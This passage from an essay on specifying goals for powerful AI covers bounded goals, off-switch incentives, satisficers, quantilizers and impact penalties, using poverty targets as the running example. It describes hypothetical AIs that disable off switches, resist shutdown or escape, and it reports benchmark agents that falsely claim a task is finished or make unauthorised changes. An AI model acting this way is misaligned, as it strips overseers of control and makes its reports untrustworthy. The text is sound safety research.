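In 2015 the UN's members replaced the eight goals with 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which have 169 targets, most of them to be met by 2030. On paper, the new list repairs many of the omissions. It covers decent work, inequality, violence against women and access to justice. The main indicator for water now measures whether it is free of contamination, and the housing target includes upgrading slums.

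Results under the Sustainable Development Goals have been poor so far. In its 2025 report, the UN judged that 35 percent of the targets it could assess were on track or making moderate progress, while 18 percent had fallen below their 2015 level. This does not show that the longer list is to blame, because the years since 2015 have included a pandemic and several large wars, whereas the Millennium Development Goals coincided with rapid growth in China and India. McArthur and Rasmussen estimated that meeting the newer targets for children and mothers would save nearly 12 million lives compared with the trends of the time.

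The breadth of the Sustainable Development Goals has drawbacks. Hardly anyone can remember 169 targets, and a government can nearly always find a few on which it is doing well. Each target also needs data, which the poorest countries are least able to collect. Before the new goals existed, Fukuda-Parr and Yamin had warned that the simplicity of the Millennium Development Goals made them persuasive, though it also caused their omissions. The new goals leave less out but have lost some of that persuasive power.

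An AI could keep track of 169 targets as easily as eight, so the main argument for a short list would not apply to it. But it would need to know what to do when two targets conflict, for example when a new road would raise incomes but destroy a forest. The Sustainable Development Goals contain no weights for such cases and leave them to governments. An AI that set the weights itself would be deciding what is best for people, which is most of what it would have to do under an open-ended mandate.

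### Human agencies and AI

The lessons about choosing indicators apply to AI almost unchanged. People who write a target for an AI will be tempted to use the statistics they already have, which would leave out whatever nobody has counted. They would make this mistake before the AI does anything, so the lessons apply even if an AI is nothing like an aid agency.

It is less clear that an AI would neglect everything outside its targets for the same reasons. Aid agencies neglected agriculture partly because they had too little money and staff for everything. An AI might be able to do far more at once, although it would still compete with other projects for land, electricity and officials' attention. The agencies and governments also had their own interests. Mayors who wanted to impress investors had a motive to misread the slum target, and an AI would not necessarily share that motive.

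The comparison with powerful AI is weakest on speed and resistance, because the goals depended on many organisations that disagreed with each other. The UN's agencies for food, labour and children at first put little effort into the new targets because they thought their own agendas mattered more. Campaigners got the UN to add targets on HIV treatment and reproductive health years after the original list. In KwaZulu-Natal, a movement of poor people had more than two years to challenge a provincial law in court before officials used it against them. These disagreements and delays made the goals less effective, but they also gave people time to correct them.

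A powerful AI working toward the same list might face far fewer obstacles. It would be unlikely to neglect hunger for years just because no strong lobby cared about it. But if it misunderstood what a city without slums required, it could act on that mistake in many countries at once, before a court in any of them had heard a case.

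## Does a bounded goal keep an AI's effort bounded?

The draft poverty target includes an instruction for the AI to stop once independent statisticians confirm success. Without that instruction, an AI that maximizes expected utility might keep working long after it had halved poverty, because meeting a bounded goal doesn't make the AI certain that it has met it.

### The cauldron

Yudkowsky's example comes from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. Arbital treats the broom as a maximizer with a job that looks limited in every respect. The job concerns one cauldron, it has a deadline of 1 pm, and the score cannot go above 1:

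$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is at least 90\% full at 1 pm} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Since the score is either 1 or 0, a plan's expected utility is simply the probability that it leaves the cauldron full. That probability never quite reaches 1. The broom's camera may be faulty, or its memory of pouring the water may be wrong. Statisticians have a principle called Cromwell's rule, which warns against giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything that logic alone doesn't settle. If each plan in a series removes a little more doubt than the one before, then

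$$E[U \mid \pi_1] < E[U \mid \pi_2] < E[U \mid \pi_3] < \dots < 1,$$

and a maximizer prefers each plan to the previous one.

The table starts at 99.9 percent, the figure that *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) uses for a broom that has filled its cauldron. The later figures are invented, but the argument depends only on the figures rising.

| Plan | Probability that the cauldron is full at 1 pm | Gain over the row above |
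|---|---|---|
| Fill the cauldron and stop | 0.999 | – |
| Add one more bucket in case of a leak | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
| Keep pouring until 1 pm | 0.99999 | 0.00009 |
| Build more brooms to guard the water | 0.999999 | 0.000009 |

The gains shrink quickly, but nothing in the score offsets them, so the broom will build more brooms for even the smallest gain. Soares stresses that the broom is following Mickey's program exactly, not rebelling. Mickey's two mistakes were leaving things he cares about, such as a dry floor, out of the score and making the broom maximize the expected score. The omission would hardly have mattered if the broom had stopped after a dozen buckets.

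### Poverty surveys and paperclips

A poverty target has the same problem, because surveys measure poverty only roughly. The World Bank's successive counts for 2024 differed by up to nearly 0.4 percent of the world's population. Suppose an AI has to bring the published share of people in extreme poverty down from 10 to 5 percent by 2040. Suppose also that the published figure has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If the true share is $p$ percent, the probability of success is

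$$P(\text{success}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{5 - p}{0.3}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| True share in 2040 | Probability that the published figure is 5% or less |
|---|---|
| 5.0% | 0.50 |
| 4.7% | 0.84 |
| 4.4% | 0.977 |
| 4.1% | 0.9987 |
| 3.8% | 0.99997 |

In a world of nine billion people, each row means 27 million fewer people in extreme poverty than the row above. This excess is welcome, unlike the water on the workshop floor. But the AI would value it only as protection against a survey that happens to overstate poverty, and it might find an easier way to get that protection. With the true share at 4.7 percent, halving the survey's error would raise the probability of success from 0.84 to 0.977, exactly as much as lifting another 27 million people out of extreme poverty. The AI could reduce the error by recording what every household buys and eats. The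 draft target's list of permitted means doesn't include such recording, but an AI could collect much of the same information while running a cash programme.

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI that has to make a million paperclips and then stop. A reasonable AI would never give zero probability to having failed, so it would expect to do slightly better by recounting the paperclips than by halting. A recount might reveal that one is missing, and the AI could then make another. Since the AI can always improve its counting equipment, it might keep building more of it, an outcome Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion. He allows for exceptions if the AI has a special kind of motivation or if its goal penalises plans with very wide effects.

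### Resources and the off switch

An AI that wants a little more certainty can also use more money, computers and time. Soares borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent to buy milk takes the safer of two routes only because it cannot fetch the milk if it is wrecked. The same reasoning applies to being switched off. If there is a 1 percent chance that Mickey will switch off the broom before the cauldron is full, disabling the switch is worth up to 0.01 to the broom, about eleven times as much as the extra bucket in the table.

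Mickey could change the score to reward the broom for shutting down when he presses a button. But the broom would then have a reason to make him press it, or to stop him from pressing it, depending on whether shutting down or filling the cauldron was easier. Soares also describes a score that makes the two outcomes equally attractive. This removes the broom's reason to influence whether Mickey presses the button, but also any reason to keep the button working. The broom might delete the code that the button depends on, or build helpers that ignore it.

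These arguments establish what would help a maximizer. Instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the same things, such as power, is often used to predict what AIs will do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that an agent may not pursue power even if power would raise its chance of achieving its goal. People, for example, keep to some scruples even when they could gain a great deal by dropping them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formally defends versions of the idea, but finds it more likely to predict behaviour where agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An AI that could reorganise national economies to reduce poverty might have such a chance, unlike a broom in a workshop.

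### Deadlines and costs

A deadline reduces the AI's incentive to keep recounting. If the paperclips have to exist by Friday, the AI gains nothing by discovering on Saturday that one is missing, so it has no use for extra equipment or time after Friday. A short deadline also limits which resources are worth acquiring beforehand. A bucket factory that takes two years to build won't help fill a cauldron by 1 pm. But the poverty target runs for about fourteen years, which is long enough for almost any investment to become useful.

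Even a short deadline doesn't give the AI a reason to stop. After 1 pm every action has the same score, so a tiny chance that the clock is fast would justify another bucket. Machinery the AI built before the deadline may also keep running. As Arbital notes, destroying the world after 1 pm wouldn't lower the broom's score.

Penalizing effort does give the AI a reason to stop. If each additional step in the cauldron table carries a penalty of 0.0005, the extra bucket is still worthwhile because it gains 0.0009, but the steps after it are not. More generally, a broom that is 99.9 percent sure of success has at most 0.001 left to gain, so it will reject any further plan with a larger penalty. This also discourages the broom from gathering resources or protecting itself, but only when the penalty exceeds what it would gain. A clever AI might disable its off switch with so little effort that the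 penalty would not deter it.

A penalty on the AI's effort also has to count work that the AI gets others to do, or the AI will build helpers and leave the work to them. If designers set the penalty too high, the AI may not start the job at all. They could also penalise the AI's impact on the world, but a maximizer might then go to extremes to keep its impact small.

### Plans that are good enough

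Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, without searching for the most extreme solution. Soares describes it as getting a system to "not try too hard". The simplest attempt is a satisficer, which accepts any plan that meets a set threshold, say 0.95. According to Arbital, this probably makes filling the cauldron a proper task, because there is no endless series of plans that each meet the threshold better than the last.

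But every plan in the cauldron table passes the threshold, including the one with extra brooms. So a satisficer's behavior depends on which acceptable plan it finds first. It will probably behave well if it considers ordinary plans before strange ones, but the threshold doesn't ensure this. Adding an upper limit wouldn't help much. A broom that needed the probability of a full cauldron to be between 95 and 96 percent could flood the workshop and then empty the cauldron with a probability of 4.5 percent.

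A satisficer may also turn itself into a maximizer, because a plan to rewrite its own program to maximize the score would easily meet its threshold. So would a plan to build a separate machine that maximizes the score. Arbital therefore says that a satisficer is not "reflectively stable", meaning that it has no reason to keep its own decision rule if it can change it. The entry lists mild optimization as an open problem, because nobody has described a rule that makes an AI stop at a sensible point and also keeps it from building a machine that goes further.

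*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. Its method, SITAlign, steers a model's answers as the model produces them, maximizing one main objective and requiring only an acceptable level of the others. For example, it might make an answer as helpful as possible while keeping it harmless enough. The method still sets no level at which the main objective is good enough, and the paper leaves open whether it reduces over-optimization, in which the score rises while the results get worse.

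### Choosing at random from the better actions

Jessica Taylor proposed a different design, the quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person is to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction $q$ of them, and picks one at random according to the base probabilities. If $q$ is 1, it imitates people. As $q$ approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that considers only actions people might take.

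Write $D(a)$ for the base probability of an action $a$, and $Q(a)$ for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of $q$, so it divides their probabilities by $q$ to make them add up to 1. It drops the other actions, which then have a probability of 0. An action on the borderline may keep only part of its probability. In every case, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves,

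$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a)$ be the harm an action does, which is never negative. The expected harm from the quantilizer is

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{E_D[c]}{q}.$$

The expected harm therefore rises by at most a factor of $1/q$, even if designers don't know which actions are harmful. Suppose a person's ordinary actions carry a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's risk is at most $0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001$, or one in ten thousand.

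For example, if one of a million equally likely plans is disastrous but has the highest score, a maximizer would always choose it. The quantilizer picks at random from the best 10,000 plans, so it would choose the disastrous one only once in 10,000 times. The quantilizer also has some protection against turning into a maximizer. If people asked to fetch water would almost never build a maximizer, the quantilizer will rarely do so either.

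The protection this bound gives depends on the base distribution. If one in a hundred base actions is disastrous, the bound at $q = 0.01$ is 1, which gives no protection. Designers also have to consider what an action would do if an AI took it. Copying files to another computer is a routine backup when an office worker does it, but an AI that copies itself there may become much harder to switch off.

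MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One difficulty is that the factor $1/q$ can apply at every step. With $q = 0.01$, a particular sequence of three actions can become up to $100^3$, or a million, times as likely as under the base distribution. A three-step catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance under that distribution could then become certain. A poverty programme involves many thousands of decisions. Designers could keep the factor at 100 by having the AI choose one complete plan for the whole programme, but they would then need a safe base distribution of complete plans.

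Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games, using recordings of people playing them and scores that did not quite match what the designer wanted. In pinball, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Systems that maximized the score exploited such loopholes in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers at what the designer wanted. But the best quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in only one game. In the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was pinball, the only game to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee requires a limit on how far the score can underestimate the AI's true performance.

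A more recent proposal changes how much an AI values resources rather than how it chooses between plans. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests training AIs so that each additional dollar matters less to them, ideally according to a utility function such as

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w},$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars. An AI with this function would prefer a 51 percent chance of about $394 to a 50 percent chance of controlling the universe. People could therefore pay it small sums not to rebel, even if its other goals were bad.

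But Forethought accepts that an AI that was nearly certain of a successful rebellion would still rebel. A limit on utility reduces an AI's interest in having more, but it doesn't reduce its interest in being more certain. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a reader suggested that valuing resources less would also stop AIs from using up the world's resources to make sure they had finished a task. This seems too hopeful, since the broom's score already has a limit and the broom still pours. One of the proposal's authors said in the same discussion that nobody has worked out how to train a quantilizer.

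### What trained systems do

The cauldron argument depends on the AI comparing plans by expected utility and acting on tiny differences. It isn't clear that today's language models, which developers train on text and on ratings of their behaviour, work this way. Forethought points out that maximizing expected utility exactly is generally too hard to compute, and that real AIs' preferences may be messy and vary with context. An agent that ignores a difference of 0.00009 would stop long before it built more brooms.

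Agents often stop too early. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients in long, complicated cases. Of 1,053 runs that left required work undone, 744 ended because the agent declared that it had finished, and only 219 because it reached the limit on its actions. Nearly all the agents that stopped early had done some of the work. Of the 717 final reports that reviewers found clearly claimed the case was complete, 32 percent came from runs that had not reached every required outcome. An agent that kept working because it was never sure it had finished would have the opposite problem.

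*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) examines agents that keep working until they judge their own work complete. It treats this judgement as a score that the agent can game. It suggests that more capable agents may become better at meeting their own standard without making progress on the actual task. An outside check would make it harder for an agent to stop too early, but it could also bring back the cauldron problem, because an agent that isn't sure its work will pass has a reason to do more than enough.

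Language models can also go far past a limit. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini to keep a quantity near 100 while it moved up and down at random. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add, and it lost points if the quantity drifted too far in either direction. Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often kept one near its target while the other moved further and further from its own. In one run, GPT-4o mini added larger and larger amounts until the second quantity was nearly 11,000 above its target.

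The models had often done well for dozens of steps before they went wrong. Overshooting lost them points, so they were not pursuing greater certainty. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models began to copy their own earlier moves. The pair tested only two small models, both now old, with ten runs each, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current agents fail this way. But it shows that a system can understand a limit, respect it for some time and then exceed it for reasons unrelated to the cauldron argument.

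A limit on the reward doesn't guarantee good behaviour in training either. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small simulated world. They also earned rewards for relieving artificial needs, somewhat like hunger, and one action relieved those needs directly. Metoyer proved that an agent could earn at most 0.75 from all such relief in one attempt, and on all 200 layouts he checked, some way of solving the task earned more.

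Even so, only 2 of 80 agents with this shortcut learned to solve the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The agents with the shortcut still acted almost at random, so they had failed to learn the task rather than found an extreme way of scoring. In one version of the experiment, every run succeeded again when each use of the shortcut carried a penalty of 0.1, but only 3 of 20 agents succeeded when the penalty was 0.01. Penalties can therefore keep an agent on its task, but designers have to know which actions to penalize and by how much.

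None of these systems behaves like the broom, but future agents might come closer, because the obvious remedy for stopping too early is to train agents to check their work and keep trying. Christiano, commenting on Arbital's list of open problems, wanted people to reject plans with very large side effects so that AIs would learn to avoid them. Yudkowsky worried that an AI might seem to have learned a concept like "very large side effects" perfectly only because its tests resembled its training, and then fail in the first situation that really mattered.

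### When the goal has no stopping point

A sovereign told to do what is best for humanity would keep working even if it had no doubt about what it had already achieved. There is always another disease to cure or accident to prevent, so further effort can bring real benefits as well as more certainty. Once the broom has filled the cauldron, all its further effort is worth at most 0.001, but if a sovereign's utility rises with each person it helps, helping the next million people may be worth as much as helping the last million. A small penalty on effort won't stop the sovereign, and a penalty large enough to stop it would also make it withhold help that people want.

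Resources and continued operation are also worth more to a sovereign than to the broom. Mickey risks an empty cauldron if he switches off the broom, but people who switch off a sovereign lose everything it expected to do for them afterwards. Even a well-meaning sovereign therefore has a stronger reason to resist, unless its values include accepting their decision. An end date would limit this incentive, but it would also make the mandate less open-ended.

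A satisficer needs a threshold, and nobody knows what level of human welfare would be enough. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, such as examples of people doing the same job reasonably safely. Governments and charities have run thousands of poverty relief programmes, so designers could have an AI choose from the best 1 percent of similar plans. Nobody has ever run the whole world for humanity's good, and the rulers who tried to run large parts of it would be poor examples for an AI to draw on.

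A sovereign might still stop because of what its mandate asks for. If people would want to make most decisions themselves, an AI that followed CEV correctly would leave those decisions to them. Yudkowsky also meant CEV to be temporary. But this works only if the AI understands people's wishes correctly, whereas a penalty on effort would limit the broom even if it were filling the wrong cauldron.

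## Can an AI reach its goal without harmful side effects?

An AI that stops on time can still do damage before it stops. A broom that fills the right cauldron to the right level may knock over every jar between the well and the workshop without lowering its score. A side effect is a change an AI causes that is neither its goal nor a consequence its users wanted from achieving it. Because nobody can list every harmful side effect in advance, some researchers have tried to make AIs avoid large changes of any kind.

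### Why "large" might be easier to define than "bad"

To tell an AI which changes are bad, people would have to explain most of what they care about. Arbital's *Low impact* describes the hope that "have few side effects" is a much simpler instruction that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training. This instruction might also cover dangers that nobody has thought of. A general penalty on change would already apply when the AI becomes able to affect something new, whereas a list of forbidden effects would need updating.

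Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the idea as a utility function:

$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here $u$ scores how well the AI does its task, such as filtering spam or curing one person's cancer. The penalty $R$ scores how much the AI changes the world, and $\mu$ is the weight on that penalty. Researchers call a formula like $R$ an impact measure. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper limit on $u$ so that no gain on the task can outweigh an enormous penalty.

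To calculate $R$, the AI has to compare the world with some alternative. Armstrong and Levinstein chose a world in which the AI never came on. The start signal could pass through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it, which would make this alternative a real possibility whose consequences the AI can estimate. They would describe each world by millions or billions of unrelated measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $X$ means that the signal got through, and $V$ is one complete set of values for the measurements, a possible penalty is

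$$R = \max_{V}\,\bigl|P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X)\bigr|.$$

One measure of an AI's impact is the largest difference that switching it on makes to the probability of any set of values for billions of measurements of the world. An AI that took over the world could hardly avoid disturbing these measurements. But with so many measurements, every exact set of values is extremely unlikely, so the AI might push the world toward quite different sets without changing any single probability by much. Adding up the differences, instead of taking the largest, would detect this shift.

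Choosing $\mu$ is also hard. Designers could start with a high value and lower it until the AI does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might leave the AI idle and the next one might make it dangerous. There may be no safe value, because the mere news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy or the development of other AIs.

### Keeping options open

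The next proposals included experiments. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted a penalty that would stop an agent from breaking a vase but let it break eggs for an omelette. An agent crossing a room loses only a little time by walking around a vase, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would prevent it from breaking either the vase or the eggs. A penalty of the right size outweighs the time saved by breaking the vase but not the value of the omelette.

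The relative reachability measure is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of its world. If a small world has 100 states and breaking a vase puts 40 of them permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.4. Breaking more vases increases the penalty. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could still get back to a chosen state, so they penalised one broken vase as much as a hundred.

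How well a penalty for side effects works depends on the baseline, the state with which the agent compares the present one. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. An agent that compared the present with the starting state took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would be an irreversible change. In another, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. Agents that compared the present with a world in which they had never acted often rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

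A "stepwise" baseline avoids both mistakes by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized only once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it later. But doing nothing can cause harm. If an AI is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The AI then isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since a crash would have spilled it anyway.

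Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

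Here $R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, not Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty. $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do on extra goal $i$ after that action, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets how strict the penalty is.

In one of their gridworlds, a crate blocks the agent's way to a goal square. On the quickest route, the agent pushes the crate down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the crate to the right and can still move it afterwards. The table gives invented values for three extra goals.

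| How well the agent could do on | After doing nothing | After pushing the crate right | After pushing it into the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra goal 1 | 10 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Extra goal 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Extra goal 3 | 6 | 5.7 | 3 |
| Total change | 0 | 0.8 | 9 |

With $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in the experiments, the penalty is $0.67 \times 0.8/24 \approx 0.02$ for pushing the crate right and $0.67 \times 9/24 \approx 0.25$ for pushing it into the corner. Reaching the goal square earns 1 but ends the game, after which the agent can do nothing for its extra goals, so it incurs the full penalty of 0.67 and keeps 0.33. Ignoring the small penalties for ordinary steps, the quick route is worth about 0.08 and the longer one about 0.31, so the agent takes the longer one. Without the penalty it would take the quick route, because earlier rewards count slightly more. If $\lambda$ were above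 1, the penalty for finishing would exceed the reward, and the agent would never reach the goal.

Five random extra goals were enough, without one about crates, because an action that destroys options tends to interfere with many goals at once. The full version of AUP, which looks several steps ahead, gave the best result in all five gridworlds, compared with three for relative reachability and two for an ordinary agent. In one gridworld, the agent could disable its off switch. The relative reachability agent did so because it was penalised only for losing abilities, and disabling the switch let it keep abilities it would otherwise have lost. AUP also penalises gains in ability, which removed that incentive.

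However, AUP measures the agent's options, not other people's. A powerful AI that moved a family off its land might find it easy to move them back, so its penalty would be small even if the family could not return without the AI's help.

### What happened in a larger world

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a harder test based on the Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies depending on its neighbours. It cautioned that impact measures needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used this test in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They rewarded agents for building or removing certain patterns of cells and separately scored how much the agents disturbed green patterns, which did not affect the reward.

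This time AUP used only one extra goal. A neural network compressed pictures of the world into a single number, and a higher number meant doing better on that goal. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained with the same method, PPO, but without the penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% of the ordinary agent's |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
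| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% of the ordinary agent's | 39% |
| Remove red patterns | About the same | About 75% |

A penalty that contained no information about green cells therefore protected many of them, sometimes without hurting performance on the task. But in the task of removing red patterns, a crude penalty on every changed cell reduced side effects much more, though it earned less reward. The crude penalty usually earned no reward in the task with random new cells. Turner and colleagues also found that their agent stopped moving when they made the AUP penalty too strong. They could not explain why four or eight extra goals gave surprisingly poor results. They mostly tested agents in the worlds where they had trained them, and side effects tended to increase when they trained on a wider variety of worlds.

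### From changed worlds to unauthorised actions

These methods suit agents that learn from a reward in a simulated world, but nobody can calculate how well a language-model agent could pursue a set of random goals after each email it sends. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents in evaluations. Work from 2026 keeps parts of the older idea but changes what the penalty or test measures.

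The closest descendant of AUP comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Several smaller language models score each action the agent is considering, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores of a cautious fallback action. The system also adjusts the strength of the penalty during use:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

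Here $\ell_t$ is the harm the last action did, $\alpha$ is the average rate of harm people will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. The penalty grows after a harmful action and shrinks after a harmless one. In a text adventure game with human ratings of ethical violations, an agent without the penalty committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5 percent and earned an average reward of 54. With a target of 15 percent, the violation rate fell to 12.7 percent and the reward stayed about the same. With a target of 5 percent, the violation rate fell to 6.2 percent, but the reward dropped to 39.5.

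This method solves Armstrong and Levinstein's problem of choosing $\mu$, but only where people can tolerate some failures, because it learns from harm that has already happened. Overman and Bayati say it is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. It also gives up much of the original hope of measuring the size of a change, because the scoring models judged matters such as honesty and fairness instead.

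Other researchers ask whether the user authorised an action. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the experimenters specified which records the agent could change and counted any other change as "collateral damage". Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8 percent for ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward Alice's email about a plan when Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The experimenters had instructed the models to ask when a request was unclear.

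Checking whether an action was authorised is much easier than measuring its total impact, and this test suits office work well. But it ignores the size of an effect. A reply sent to the wrong person counts as a side effect, while a doubling in the price of rice caused by a fully authorised cash programme would not.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) also uses the idea of reversibility, in a more practical form. It sorts agents' actions into five classes, from reading a file to sending information to outsiders, which nobody can take back. To restore the earlier state exactly, the agent needs a full record of it and the authority to bring it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Undoing an action can also destroy work that other people have done since. In one experiment, deleting a table that an agent had created made a database look just as it had before, but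 it also erased a row that someone else had added.

Before anyone approves an action, *POLAR* (2026) grades how reversible it is and shows the steps that would undo it. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes a filter that uses records of past runs to cap the probability of an unsafe outcome during a bounded task. These tools are useful for deleted files and mistaken payments, where people can say in advance what would count as undoing the action or as an unsafe outcome, but they are less useful for a change in a region's economy.

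### Curing cancer while changing nothing else

Yudkowsky's objections to impact measures concern an AI powerful enough to find strange ways of keeping its measured impact low. In his example on Arbital, people ask an AI to cure cancer while keeping the world as close as possible to how it would have been if the AI had done nothing. A cure lowers the death rate, which is a large change. The AI could cancel that change by killing as many people as the cure saves. This is called offsetting, and the agent that returned the vase to the belt did a harmless version of it.

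The AI could also try to prevent everything else from changing. It might alter its programmers' minds so that they behave as they would have without a cure, or spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies on its expected course. Any action slightly disturbs the air and may change where a hurricane forms months later, so the AI might build a system to control the weather and prevent further disturbance. But if the measure already treats every action as a huge change to the weather, the AI has no reason to avoid sending a hurricane wherever it is useful.

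Armstrong and Yudkowsky's disagreement over this goes back to an earlier forum post by Armstrong, *The mathematics of reduced impact*. In the comments, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that answers "yes" to a question about mathematics. The answer makes the reader sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then escapes and destroys Florida itself, to keep its impact low. He argued that a huge penalty on impact would tend to produce an AI that exerts a great deal of power.

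Christiano replied that the AI can always choose to do nothing. If the most it can gain from its task is 1, it will never accept a penalty above 1, so designers need only a measure that reliably gives massive interventions a larger penalty. He added that the penalty would depend on what the AI expects, and it can't predict which hurricanes a sneeze will cause. This is a good answer for a weak AI, but for a stronger one it depends on whether the measure registers enormous hidden machinery even when all the visible results cancel out. Arbital also raises a problem with counting only foreseeable effects, asking whether an AI could then release poison as long as it did not know whom the poison would hurt.

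The stepwise baseline partly solves the problem of offsetting. Once the cure exists, killing patients is a change compared with doing nothing from then on, so the AI is penalized for it. But the same rule also penalizes the AI for repairing damage it caused, such as cleaning up a leak from its factory, because that is also a change compared with doing nothing.

A stepwise comparison with doing nothing does not help when the outcome would be nearly the same either way. Suppose two AIs share a task, and each would do all of it if the other stopped. Each can count its own impact as almost zero, because the world would be nearly the same without its contribution, even though together they may transform the world. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing this problem and adds that a single AI might even create the same situation by building its own backup.

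Armstrong and Levinstein show how similar reasoning can be useful. In their example, two AIs help aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each plans as if the other were switched off. Neither coordinate alone would let the laser hit anything, so each AI can regard its work as having a low impact. The arrangement fails if the AIs can see each other working. Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest making AIs ignore one another to prevent several small impacts from adding up to a large one, but they call this a patch, not a proof that no further problems exist.

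### A goal that is supposed to change the world

Ending poverty, unlike turning a car pink, would inevitably change much else in the world. Families with more money buy more food, which raises prices. They leave bad employers, move to cities, see more of their children survive and may stop voting as their landlords tell them to. Many of these changes are reasons to want an end to poverty, but an impact measure would count nearly all of them as impact. Armstrong's forum post suggested measuring, among other things, the GDP of every country and the volume of sewage pumped through every city, both of which a successful poverty programme ought to change.

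A strict penalty would therefore stop the AI from reaching its goal, and even a milder one could lead it to choose a worse method. Suppose an AI can lift everyone over the poverty line in two ways, each with $u = 1$. It can give people cash, which changes markets, towns and elections and has an impact of 0.5. Or it can hand out fixed rations to people who must stay in their villages, which has an impact of 0.2. Cash scores $1 - 0.5\mu$ and rations score $1 - 0.2\mu$, so the AI prefers rations whenever $\mu > 0$. The penalty discourages any change beyond raising incomes, including changes that would benefit poor people.

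An impact measure could exempt whatever follows from reaching the goal, but Arbital objects that this exempts too much. If the AI paints the cars with pink machines that copy themselves, the machines' spread also follows from the paint job. Similarly, if people escape poverty, their new spending might raise the price of grain until people just above the poverty line go hungry. Because that hunger would follow from reaching the goal, the AI would not have to count it and would have no reason to ship in more grain. Designers could exempt only the good consequences, but they would then have to define "good", which an impact measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

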